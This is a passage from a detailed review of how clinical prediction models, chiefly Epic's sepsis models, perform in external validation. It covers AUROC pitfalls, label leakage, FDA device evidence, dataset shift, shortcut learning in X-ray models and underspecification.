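| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 3 | 217,885 |
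| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 2 | 93,863 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 | 63,775 |
| Admission from the emergency department | not given | 0.84 | 1 | 329,194 |

Epic's figures for two of the models almost exactly match independent results. The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, has an AUROC of 0.80 according to Epic and 0.79 in independent evaluations. Several hospitals reported higher values than Epic did, up to 0.85. Epic's figure for the model that predicts death in intensive care was just as close, although only the Mayo Clinic tested that model independently.

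The evidence that the readmission model performs worse than Epic reported is weaker than Patel and colleagues suggest. They count it among three models whose confidence intervals do not overlap with Epic's, but the two intervals meet at 0.73. The AUROC at one of the three Duke hospitals in the review was 0.76, higher than Epic's own figure. The worst result, 0.51, came from 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital, who are very different from typical inpatients.

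For the end-of-life model, the gap between 0.89 and 0.76 probably overstates how far off Epic's figure was. The largest study, of 215,731 people aged 65 or older, found an AUROC of 0.82, which is still well below 0.89. The other two studies together covered about 2,150 cancer patients and found 0.73 and 0.71. When results differ this much, the pooling method gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones, so the two cancer studies lowered the average considerably. Their patients were also more alike in their risk of death than older people in general, which makes them harder to rank.

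Two of the three studies behind the sepsis figure come from the same Michigan hospital and cover overlapping dates, so some patients are counted twice. The average also leaves out the 0.83 from Prisma, perhaps because Patel and colleagues excluded studies that were mainly about the effects of an intervention. But the three studies report eleven separate results, nine of them from one hospital network, and the highest, 0.72, is below the bottom of Epic's range.

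A model with an accurately reported AUROC can still miss many patients and give mostly false alerts. At one threshold in the Yale New Haven hospitals, the deterioration index caught half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of its alerts were correct. At a higher threshold, 14% of its alerts were correct, but it caught only a quarter of those patients.

Epic responded that most of these studies tested its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model has built-in tools for retraining or adjusting it on a hospital's own past data. In the same statement, included in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said it already advises customers to validate models locally, as the review recommends.

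Early evidence on version 2, which Epic released in 2022, supports the company's reported figures. Epic reports an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88, and Dutta and colleagues measured 0.89 after training the model on their own hospitals' records. Their PPV also agreed with Epic's. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems, along with a low PPV. But hospitals have been slow to switch. Dutta and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, 125 health care organisations were running version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were running version 2.

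### Two more tests of vendors' models

A model can perform worse than its vendor reported and still be useful. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues (2025) tested a vendor's sepsis model for children in two emergency departments. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted the team to meet about the child. The model's predictions were less accurate than the vendor reported, which the researchers attributed to local workflows, record-keeping and patients.

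They also compared care before and after the hospitals introduced the alert. Afterward, children with sepsis received their first intravenous fluids about 17 minutes sooner. The average time to first antibiotics fell from 112 minutes to 102, though this difference could just barely be due to chance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741 children with sepsis) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could also be due to chance. The study has no comparison group, so other changes in the hospitals over those three years might explain some of the improvement. The team meetings may still have helped, even though the scores that triggered them were less accurate than advertised.

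Epic's opioid risk score is the reverse case, with a good AUROC even though it identifies very few patients. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues followed 704,764 primary care patients with no diagnosis of opioid use disorder in three health systems for a year (*External validation of Epic's Risk of Opioid Abuse and Overdose Model*, 2026). By the end, 2,362 of them had received the diagnosis or overdosed. The model's c-statistic (here the same as the AUROC) was 0.815.

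At the threshold for high risk, however, the model flagged only about 2,700 people, including 185 of the 2,362 patients who later had the outcome, a sensitivity of 8%. About 7% of those it flagged had the outcome, which is about 20 times the average risk in the study, so the model did identify people at high risk. Its predicted risks were also badly calibrated, and were too low for the patients who later had the outcome.

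### How an accurate figure can still mislead

To calculate an AUROC for a sepsis alert, researchers have to decide which patients had sepsis, which of the model's scores to count, and whether to compare patients or individual scores. Different honest choices can produce very different AUROCs for the same model.

#### The definition of the outcome

Dutta and colleagues tested version 2 in silent mode for five and a half months in 2024 at nine hospitals in Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. They compared its scores from 198,494 encounters with three standard definitions of sepsis. The PPVs are for thresholds that balance sensitivity and specificity.

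| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research; the model's training data | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reports on hospital quality | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | CDC surveillance | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same patients and scores but a different definition of sepsis, and the AUROC ranges from 0.85 to 0.94. SEP-1 requires signs of inflammation, such as a fast heart rate, together with a failing organ. The model uses many of the same measurements, which may be why it performs best on this definition. The CDC's definition also requires several days of antibiotics, which depends partly on doctors' later decisions.

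Depending on the definition of sepsis, a vendor could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.94 and a critic 0.85. A hospital that chose SEP-1, the definition with the highest AUROC, would not get the most reliable alerts. Fewer patients meet SEP-1 than Sepsis-3, so a smaller share of the alerts is correct.

The choice of patients matters as much. In 68% of the encounters, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Including them raises the AUROC, because it is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone who is critically ill. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters.

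This makes it risky to compare version 2's 0.89 with version 1's 0.63 at Michigan, where the study included only hospitalized patients. Some of the difference comes from which patients were studied. Version 2 still seems to be better. When Currey and Tarabichi (2025) tested both versions in a single emergency department using the Sepsis-3 definition, version 1 scored 0.77 and version 2 scored 0.90.

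#### Scores that arrive after the doctor has acted

A sepsis alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how well version 1 performed at that stage, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them (4.9%) with sepsis. The first of three analyses included all scores up to the end of the stay. The second included only scores issued before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The third also excluded scores issued after a clinician had ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders suggests that someone already suspects sepsis.

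| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores in the stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order for tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model ranks patients slightly worse than chance. Its PPV of 5% is about what choosing patients at random would give, because 4.9% of patients had sepsis.

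With all the scores included, version 1 did better at Michigan than Epic had said it would, so the low figure from Wong and colleagues does not mean that Michigan's patients were unusually hard to assess. Much of the gap may come from which scores the researchers counted. Kamran and colleagues point out that other hospitals with strong results had used every score from the stay.

The model could pick up doctors' suspicions because antibiotic orders are one of its inputs. Researchers call it label leakage when information about the answer gets into the data used for the prediction. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the study, says she suspects that the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four kinds of order before the patient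 met the criteria, so a hint was often available to the model.

Leakage is only part of the explanation. Prediction is also harder for any model early in a stay, when there is less information about the patient. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they removed the later scores. Version 1 fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. One would expect this extra drop from a model that relies on doctors' decisions, but the simple model's result suggests that nearly any model would have performed poorly at that stage with that hospital's data.

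Version 2 has done better on this test. When Dutta and colleagues removed the scores issued after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, the AUROC barely changed. When they removed the scores issued after the first lactate test, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop matters because a lactate test was the first of the orders in nearly half the cases at Michigan. But 0.75 is still well above 0.47, which suggests that version 2 can warn staff about some patients they do not yet suspect of having sepsis.

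#### Counting patients or counting scores

A sepsis model may score one patient hundreds of times. Most studies use encounter-level evaluation, which keeps one score per hospital visit, usually the highest. In prediction-level evaluation, researchers check whether sepsis followed each score within a set number of hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 of Epic's sepsis model both by hospital stay and by individual score. The study covered 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, 1,049 of them with sepsis, and used the model as Epic supplies it, without local retraining. Counting each stay once gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or six false alerts for every correct one. Counting each score as it arrived gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of 4%, or 24 false alerts for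 every correct one.

The higher figure depends on knowing whether and when a patient will develop sepsis, which nobody knows at the bedside. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before onset, which leaves out earlier false alarms, such as one two days before. For all other patients, they used the highest score from the whole stay. Those patients stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

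To calculate the lower figure, the researchers started two hours after admission. They took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They repeated this every hour and averaged the results, giving more weight to hours with more patients. This is closer to the situation of a nurse who has just received an alert and wants to know whether the patient is likely to develop sepsis soon.

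A hospital's alert settings can also affect how well a model works, even if the model itself stays the same. Tuttle and colleagues silenced the alert for eight hours each time it fired, as many hospitals do to spare their staff repeated alerts. The AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms were blocking later alerts that would have been correct.

The drop from 0.86 to 0.62 may not be typical. Dutta and colleagues tested their locally trained version, also predicting eight hours ahead, and found 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction. The retraining may explain part of the difference. The method may explain another part, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stays. Their result therefore excludes any accuracy the model gains from sepsis being more likely soon after arrival, when 72% of their cases began.

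The right way of counting depends on the purpose. A manager who wants to know how many septic patients the alert will catch before onset can use the figure per stay, but needs the figure per alert to plan the nurses' workload. The two figures also differed in the first Michigan study. At a PPV of 12%, staff must assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis at some point in the stay. If they reassessed patients each time the score passed the threshold, they would have to assess 109 to find one with sepsis in the next four hours.

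### Public evidence on devices that regulators have cleared

Wong and colleagues thought that loose federal regulation had helped models like Epic's spread. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many other narrow AI products, but nearly all of them reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not always have to run a new clinical study, so FDA review does not guarantee better public evidence.

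*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the FDA's public documents for 903 AI devices. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and were unclear for the remaining 180. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 183 had a published sensitivity, 82 had a published AUROC, and 12 had a randomised trial.

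Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, half of them within about 14 months of approval. Of the recalled devices, 30% had a reported clinical study, compared with 57% of the others. Faulty hardware could account for much of the difference, since two thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the rest, so the comparison doesn't show that testing prevents recalls.

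A buyer also needs to know where a company tested its product and on how many people. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a review of 691 devices, found the study's sample size for 47% of them, with a median of 300 people or samples, and the locations of the test sites for 18%. For the other 82%, a hospital cannot tell from the public record whether the test sites were similar to its own.

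In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. The title claims more than the method can support, because the researchers found the trials mostly through links on the FDA's own pages and would have missed any that the FDA had not linked. Three is better read as a minimum. The researchers also acknowledge that the FDA holds safety information it does not publish.

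More than three quarters of these devices are for radiology, and many analyse scans instead of predicting what will happen to a patient. A company can test software that finds fractures on X-rays by comparing its readings with those of experts, without following patients for months. The lack of outcome trials is therefore less alarming for such software than for products that predict outcomes. Companies have less excuse for leaving out test sites and accuracy figures, which they could easily publish.

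### Whether narrow models are easier to check

Relins and Birks are right that a narrow model is comparatively easy to check. The Michigan researchers compared the model's scores, which their hospital had already stored, with what happened to the patients, so they did not need Epic's cooperation or a new kind of test. When people later disagreed about definitions and timing, researchers could go back to the records and calculate how much each choice mattered.

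Epic decided in advance what counted as a correct answer, as Relins and Birks expect a narrow model's developers to do, but the Michigan researchers thought its definition was wrong for the hospital's purpose. A buyer who saw only "AUROC 0.76 to 0.83" could not have known that the definition was open to dispute.

Someone also has to check the vendor's performance claims. Epic says its customers can see the full formula and the accuracy data, which is more than some vendors disclose. But the documents that Patel and colleagues cite for Epic's figures are on a website that requires institutional access, so outsiders can't readily look them up. At Michigan, the checking depended on a university hospital with its own data scientists. In an editorial published with the study by Wong and colleagues, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente argued that health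 systems should pay for such people, just as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients. They expected the work to get harder as vendors moved from logistic regression to more complex methods. Version 2 of Epic's model uses one such method, which combines many decision trees.

The spread of version 1 is the strongest evidence against trusting a model merely because it can be checked. It was a logistic regression for a common disease, about as easy to test as hospital AI gets, yet hundreds of hospitals had it by the time the Michigan results appeared, three years after its release. Four years later, 125 organisations still used it. Some may have had good reason to, if their own results looked like Prisma's, but Epic's count does not show how many had tested it on their own patients.

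## Why accuracy changes from one hospital to another

A sepsis alert has the same task at every hospital, but the data it receives may differ. Version 1 of Epic's model was the same software everywhere, yet its AUROC varied widely between hospitals. Some causes of such a gap need only a simple correction or none at all, while others mean that the model has learned something false. A lower AUROC does not show which kind of cause is responsible.

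### What can differ between hospitals

Statisticians describe dataset shift in terms of a model's inputs, X, such as age, temperature and blood results, and the outcome, Y, such as sepsis. P(X) is the mix of patients, or how often each combination of inputs occurs. P(Y) is the prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome. The model is meant to estimate P(Y|X), the probability of Y given X, which is the risk among patients with the same inputs.

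P(X), the mix of patients, differs between a hospital in a retirement town and one beside a university. P(Y), the frequency of the outcome, differs between an ordinary hospital and a stroke centre that receives suspected strokes from a whole region. P(Y|X) differs when patients with the same inputs have different risks at different hospitals, perhaps because one hospital gives antibiotics earlier or because many of its patients have an illness that the inputs don't include. Hospitals also record data differently. Two hospitals may both have a column called "sepsis" but fill it in by different rules, so that X and Y have the same names but different meanings.

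These differences often occur together. A hospital with older patients will usually have a higher prevalence of a disease that is more common in old age, even if the risk at each age is the same everywhere. Researchers therefore can't identify the cause from a difference in prevalence alone, and the right correction depends on that cause.

### When AUROC falls but every prediction is right

The model in the earlier example predicted risk accurately at both hospitals, but its AUROC was 0.76 at one and 0.60 at the other, only because the second hospital's patients were more alike. Retraining on the second hospital's records would not raise the AUROC there, because the predicted risks are already accurate. Raising it would require new inputs that distinguish between similar patients.

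*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) proves that if a model's predicted risk is right for every kind of patient in the development data, it stays right for any new mix of those kinds of patients. The proof assumes that P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the patient's predictors, is the same in the development data and the new setting. It does not cover kinds of patients missing from the development data.

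Van Amsterdam argues that whether calibration or the AUROC holds steady at a new hospital depends on the direction of cause and effect. In prognosis, the inputs usually help cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol contribute to a later heart attack. Patients at a new hospital have a different mix of ages and cholesterol levels, but the same levels lead to the same risk, so calibration should hold while the AUROC changes. In diagnosis, the outcome causes the inputs, as a heart attack causes chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing. Heart attacks are more or less common among patients at a new hospital, but each one produces the same signs, so the AUROC should hold while calibration fails.

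A model whose AUROC and calibration are both unchanged at a new hospital has passed a weaker test than it seems, because the two hospitals are probably very similar. An unchanged AUROC can also be a coincidence. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016) describes a case in which the inputs predicted the outcome less strongly in the new place, but the patients there varied more. These changes offset each other, and a statistical test based on the AUROC wrongly indicated that the populations were alike.

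To check the theory, van Amsterdam compared original and later AUROCs for 342 cardiovascular models. The variance of the change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data didn't include calibration. Real models also mix the two directions. A sepsis alert is prognostic because it predicts a future event, but it relies partly on fever and blood changes that the infection may already be causing. Both its AUROC and its calibration may therefore change at another hospital.

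Differences in patient mix explain much, but not most, of the measured loss in accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median in new data to 0.68, so about a third of the loss arose because the new patients were more alike than those in the development data. The new data came from clinical trials, which tend to admit similar patients, so the share might be smaller in ordinary hospitals.

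### Correcting for prevalence

If two hospitals differ only in how common the disease is, a hospital can correct the predictions with one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital ÷ odds of disease at the old one)

A model built where 10% of patients have a disease might predict a 20% risk for a patient at a new hospital where 3% have it.

- The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25.
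- The prevalence odds are 10 to 90 (0.111) at the old hospital and 3 to 97 (0.031) at the new one, which gives a ratio of 0.278.
- The new odds are 0.25 × 0.278 = 0.070, which is a risk of about 6.5%.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem. A patient's odds of disease are the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the patient's inputs occur in people with the disease than in people without it. If these frequencies are the same in both hospitals, so is the likelihood ratio, and only the prevalence odds need replacing. In a logistic regression, this means subtracting 1.28 from every patient's total *z*. The order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUROC doesn't either.

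The correction can do harm if the prevalence is lower for another reason. Suppose the new hospital has less disease only because its patients are younger, and the model already uses age as an input. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% then has a 20% risk, but the correction would lower the prediction to 6.5%, which might lead a doctor to send a sick patient home.

Adjusting predictions for prevalence also fails when the disease looks different in the two places. A specialist centre may see more advanced cases with more obvious signs, which changes the likelihood ratio too. Van Amsterdam notes that reviews of diagnostic models find sensitivity and specificity varying with prevalence, which should not happen if prevalence were the only difference. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (2023), a guideline for studies that cover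 several sites, warns that places with very different prevalence may also have a different patient mix. If a hospital appears to have fewer cases only because its staff record fewer of them, the adjustment will lower its predictions even though its patients' actual risks have not changed.

### One sepsis model in nine hospitals

The AUROC of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model varied between hospitals, which differences in prevalence alone would not explain. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2023), Lyons and colleagues tested that version, unchanged, on more than 800,000 patient encounters in nine hospitals of one network between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel and colleagues later obtained the results for each hospital from them.

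| Share of encounters with sepsis | Encounters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 172,929 | 0.72 |
| 4.8% | 34,065 | 0.72 |
| 5.2% | 40,571 | 0.66 |
| 6.5% | 33,958 | 0.60 |
| 7.2% | 54,206 | 0.69 |
| 7.7% | 64,154 | 0.69 |
| 8.2% | 74,963 | 0.70 |
| 12.0% | 233,875 | 0.54 |
| 12.1% | 97,996 | 0.56 |

According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell from other problems in people who are already very ill. A patient on chemotherapy may have a fever, a fast heart rate and abnormal blood counts without having sepsis.

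That explanation is plausible, but nine hospitals are too few to separate the effects of these features, which probably often occur together. The link with sepsis rates also depends heavily on the two hospitals at the bottom of the table. It is weak among the other seven, where the model did better at the hospital with 8.2% sepsis than at those with 5.2% and 6.5%.

The researchers concluded that such models may be "most useful at lower-acuity hospitals", meaning those with less severely ill patients. The models do rank patients better there, but their alerts are not necessarily correct more often. Suppose the hospitals with the highest and lowest AUROCs each set a threshold that catches half of their septic patients, and that scores follow bell curves of equal width. About 9% of alerts would be correct at the first hospital in the table, which has the highest AUROC, and about 13% at the hospital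 with the lowest, 0.54, because sepsis is three times as common there. But the alert at that hospital would fire for 45% of patients, and 13% is hardly better than the 12% staff would get by choosing patients at random.

### Columns with the same name

Differences in how hospitals record data are hard to notice because the software runs normally and gives no warning. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from intensive care. The researchers took a neural network trained on a public American dataset and applied it, without retraining, to 40,132 admissions at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Each hour, the network estimated whether sepsis would begin in the next six hours. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American patients held back for testing and 0.67 in Berlin.

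Part of the gap may have come from the definition of sepsis. The standard research definition requires a suspected infection, which researchers usually identify from antibiotics and a laboratory culture. The Berlin data had no culture results, so the team counted an infection when a patient received antibiotics for at least three days. Some patients would meet only one of these definitions.

The inputs may also have contributed to the fall in accuracy. For each of its 52 measurements, the network also received a flag showing whether the value was missing. Such flags can improve predictions, since doctors order more tests for patients who worry them. Do and colleagues acknowledge that the flags may also reflect the habits of a particular site. If one hospital measures lactate (a blood chemical that rises in severe illness) only when a doctor is worried, and another measures it every morning,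 a missing lactate result is reassuring only at the first hospital. The study did not measure how much of the fall came from the flags, the definition, the patients or their treatment.

Patient populations can differ even between departments of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) examined which measurements distinguish septic patients from others in nine departments of one hospital. In the emergency department, 95% of the measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 38% in intensive care. Only lactate had a significant link in every department. Some of this difference could be due to sample size, since a department with fewer patients yields fewer significant results. But simple scores with fixed rules also ranked patients less well in departments where the measurements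 they use had weaker links with sepsis, while machine-learning models performed more consistently. A more complex model is therefore not always more fragile, because one that combines many measurements can lose one and still use the others.

### Shortcut learning

A model can also be accurate at the hospital where it was trained because of shortcut learning, which means it relies on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the Mount Sinai images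 but about 1% of the others.

The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test images. The researchers never tested a network on patients whose images they had used to train it.

| Trained on | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
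| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on images from both hospitals had a high AUROC, 0.931, when tested on a mixture of images from the same two hospitals. But on images from either hospital alone, it was no better than a network trained only at that hospital. It could do well on the mixture by identifying where each image came from and giving the Mount Sinai patients higher scores. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

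Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the source. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among patients on the wards. A model built for a single hospital can therefore also use where an X-ray was taken to predict pneumonia.

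The researchers then tested whether prevalence was the cause. They drew sets of 10,000 patients from each of the two sources and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. With 5% prevalence in both, the AUROC was 0.74 on new images from the same sources and 0.73 on images from Indiana. As the imbalance grew, the AUROC rose on the same sources and fell in Indiana, reaching 0.90 and 0.64 when nearly all of the cases were at Mount Sinai.

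This complicates the argument that varied training data protects a model. Data from two hospitals gave the network a shortcut that data from one would not have contained. But the network trained on both sources had the highest AUROC in Indiana, 0.815, though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the difference could be due to chance. Combining sources may help if each contains a similar share of sick patients, or if there are so many sources that recognising one is of little use.

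Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar result for hip fractures. A neural network had an AUROC of 0.78 on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched them on the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, which suggests that almost everything the network had learned was about who gets an X-ray and on which machine.

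Developers repeated the mistake on a large scale during the covid-19 pandemic, when they needed images quickly and took them from wherever they could. If the images of infected patients come from one collection and the rest from another, anything that distinguishes the two collections will look like a sign of covid-19. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined several such systems and found that they relied on features of this kind and seemed accurate but failed in new hospitals. A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) gives such shortcut learning as a major reason.

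DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a good result on external data does not prove that a model relies on signs of the disease, because the same shortcut may exist in many hospitals. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the NIH images of collapsed lungs show the tube, which is much easier to detect than the collapse. A model that detects tubes might pass external validation almost anywhere and still miss untreated patients, for whom detection matters most.

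Careful data collection can prevent some of this. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks designed to look for particular shortcuts in four collections of covid-19 X-rays. Differences in sharpness and contrast alone were enough to separate infected patients from the others in a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three may contain shortcuts that the detectors were not built to find, but the result suggests that the problem lies more in how people gather images than in neural networks themselves. The 2025 paper extends this approach with free software that checks large sets of X-rays before anyone trains a model on them.

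### Models that tie at home

Ordinary testing often cannot weed out models that use shortcuts, and *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. A training procedure is underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-back data from the same source. Testing on that data gives no reason to choose one model over another, although they may behave very differently on data from elsewhere.

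One hospital might measure lactate only when doctors suspect sepsis, and those suspicions might usually be right. A model that uses the lactate level and a model that uses only whether the test was ordered would then identify the same patients and have equal AUROCs. At a second hospital that measures lactate in everyone who arrives, the model that uses the level would work as before, but the other would give every patient a high score. The first hospital's records could not show which model was better, however many patients they covered.

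Modern methods make such ties common. A neural network has millions of adjustable weights (the one in the pneumonia study had almost seven million), and training starts from random values, so two runs on the same records produce different models. Internal validation can detect overfitting but not underspecification. More patients from the same hospital would fix overfitting but might not reduce underspecification.

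A set of schizophrenia trials shows both problems. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which patients in an antipsychotic drug trial would be in remission after four weeks of treatment. They had 217 predictors for each of 1,513 patients from five international trials, which had used the same symptom scale and collected similar data. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which 0.5 is chance.

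| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

Accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.54. Two thirds of that fall, from 0.72 to 0.60, was due to overfitting and occurred before the models were tested outside their own trials. Accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when the models were applied to other trials, a drop that looks small only because little accuracy was left to lose. Training on four trials instead of one did not help.

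Chekroud and colleagues offer several explanations. The patients may have been too different, since the trials covered teenagers, older adults, people in a first episode and people who had been ill for years. But the models did poorly even when the trials were most similar. The data may have lacked important predictors, such as stress at home or social isolation. Outcomes may also depend on details of how a trial recruits and treats people. Those details are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on it cannot learn their effect.

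Later work on the same problem has been more encouraging. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that predictions carried over to new patients when the model used 33 informative predictors, even with only 384 patients for training, but failed to carry over when many uninformative predictors were added, even with 1,414 patients. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) built models on two groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in a first episode of psychosis, and tested each model on the other group. Balanced accuracy for remission was 62% to 69% within the same group and 64% to 66% in the other group. A version with only eight or nine variables did about as well.

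Given these results, "illusory" is too strong a word for the whole field. The results also suggest that the 217 predictors were part of the problem, because each irrelevant one gives the model another way to overfit its own trial. But developers who look only at results from their own data have an incentive to add predictors, because doing so nearly always improves those results.

### How often models lose accuracy

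Famous failures are poor evidence of how a typical model performs. Reviews of many external validations are better evidence, although they cover only models that somebody chose to test. In a registry of 1,382 cardiovascular models, 58% had never been externally validated by 2017.

Cardiology models have often lost much of their accuracy in external validation. The fall from 0.76 to 0.64 in the study of 104 models is 16% of the AUROC but 46% of its margin above 0.5, the value expected from ranking patients at random. *Regional Validation and Recalibration of Clinical Predictive Models* (2017) measured the loss of that margin for three models of death from heart failure and found a median loss of 35% across four world regions. One of the three had an AUROC of 0.75 in its development data, 0.70 in North America and 0.54 in South America.

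Radiology models have usually lost less. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) compared internal and external results in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average, ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss, and fell by no more than 10% in 78% of the studies. A second review found similar results. According to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, a team at Johns Hopkins University found that more than 80% of 86 algorithms did worse on external data and that 24% did substantially worse, which *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* defines as a loss of more than 10%. If moving to a new hospital made no difference, only about half of the algorithms would do worse, by chance.

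A 6% fall would take an algorithm's AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.85, a loss of 13% or 14% of its margin above 0.5. The losses in cardiology were much larger. Van Amsterdam's theory offers one possible reason, since reading a scan is diagnosis and a diagnostic model's AUROC should change less from one hospital to another. The radiology studies may also understate the loss. Many of them used public image collections for their external test, which may be cleaner than the images a hospital routinely produces, and developers whose algorithms failed external tests may not have published the results.

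An average loss also doesn't show how much results vary. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (2026), average sensitivity was 92% in studies with only internal validation and 90% in those with external validation. But the external results varied so much that the sensitivity in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between 32% and 99%. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* (2024) describes a model that predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage. The model's AUROC averaged 0.74 across many groups of patients but ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 in individual groups.

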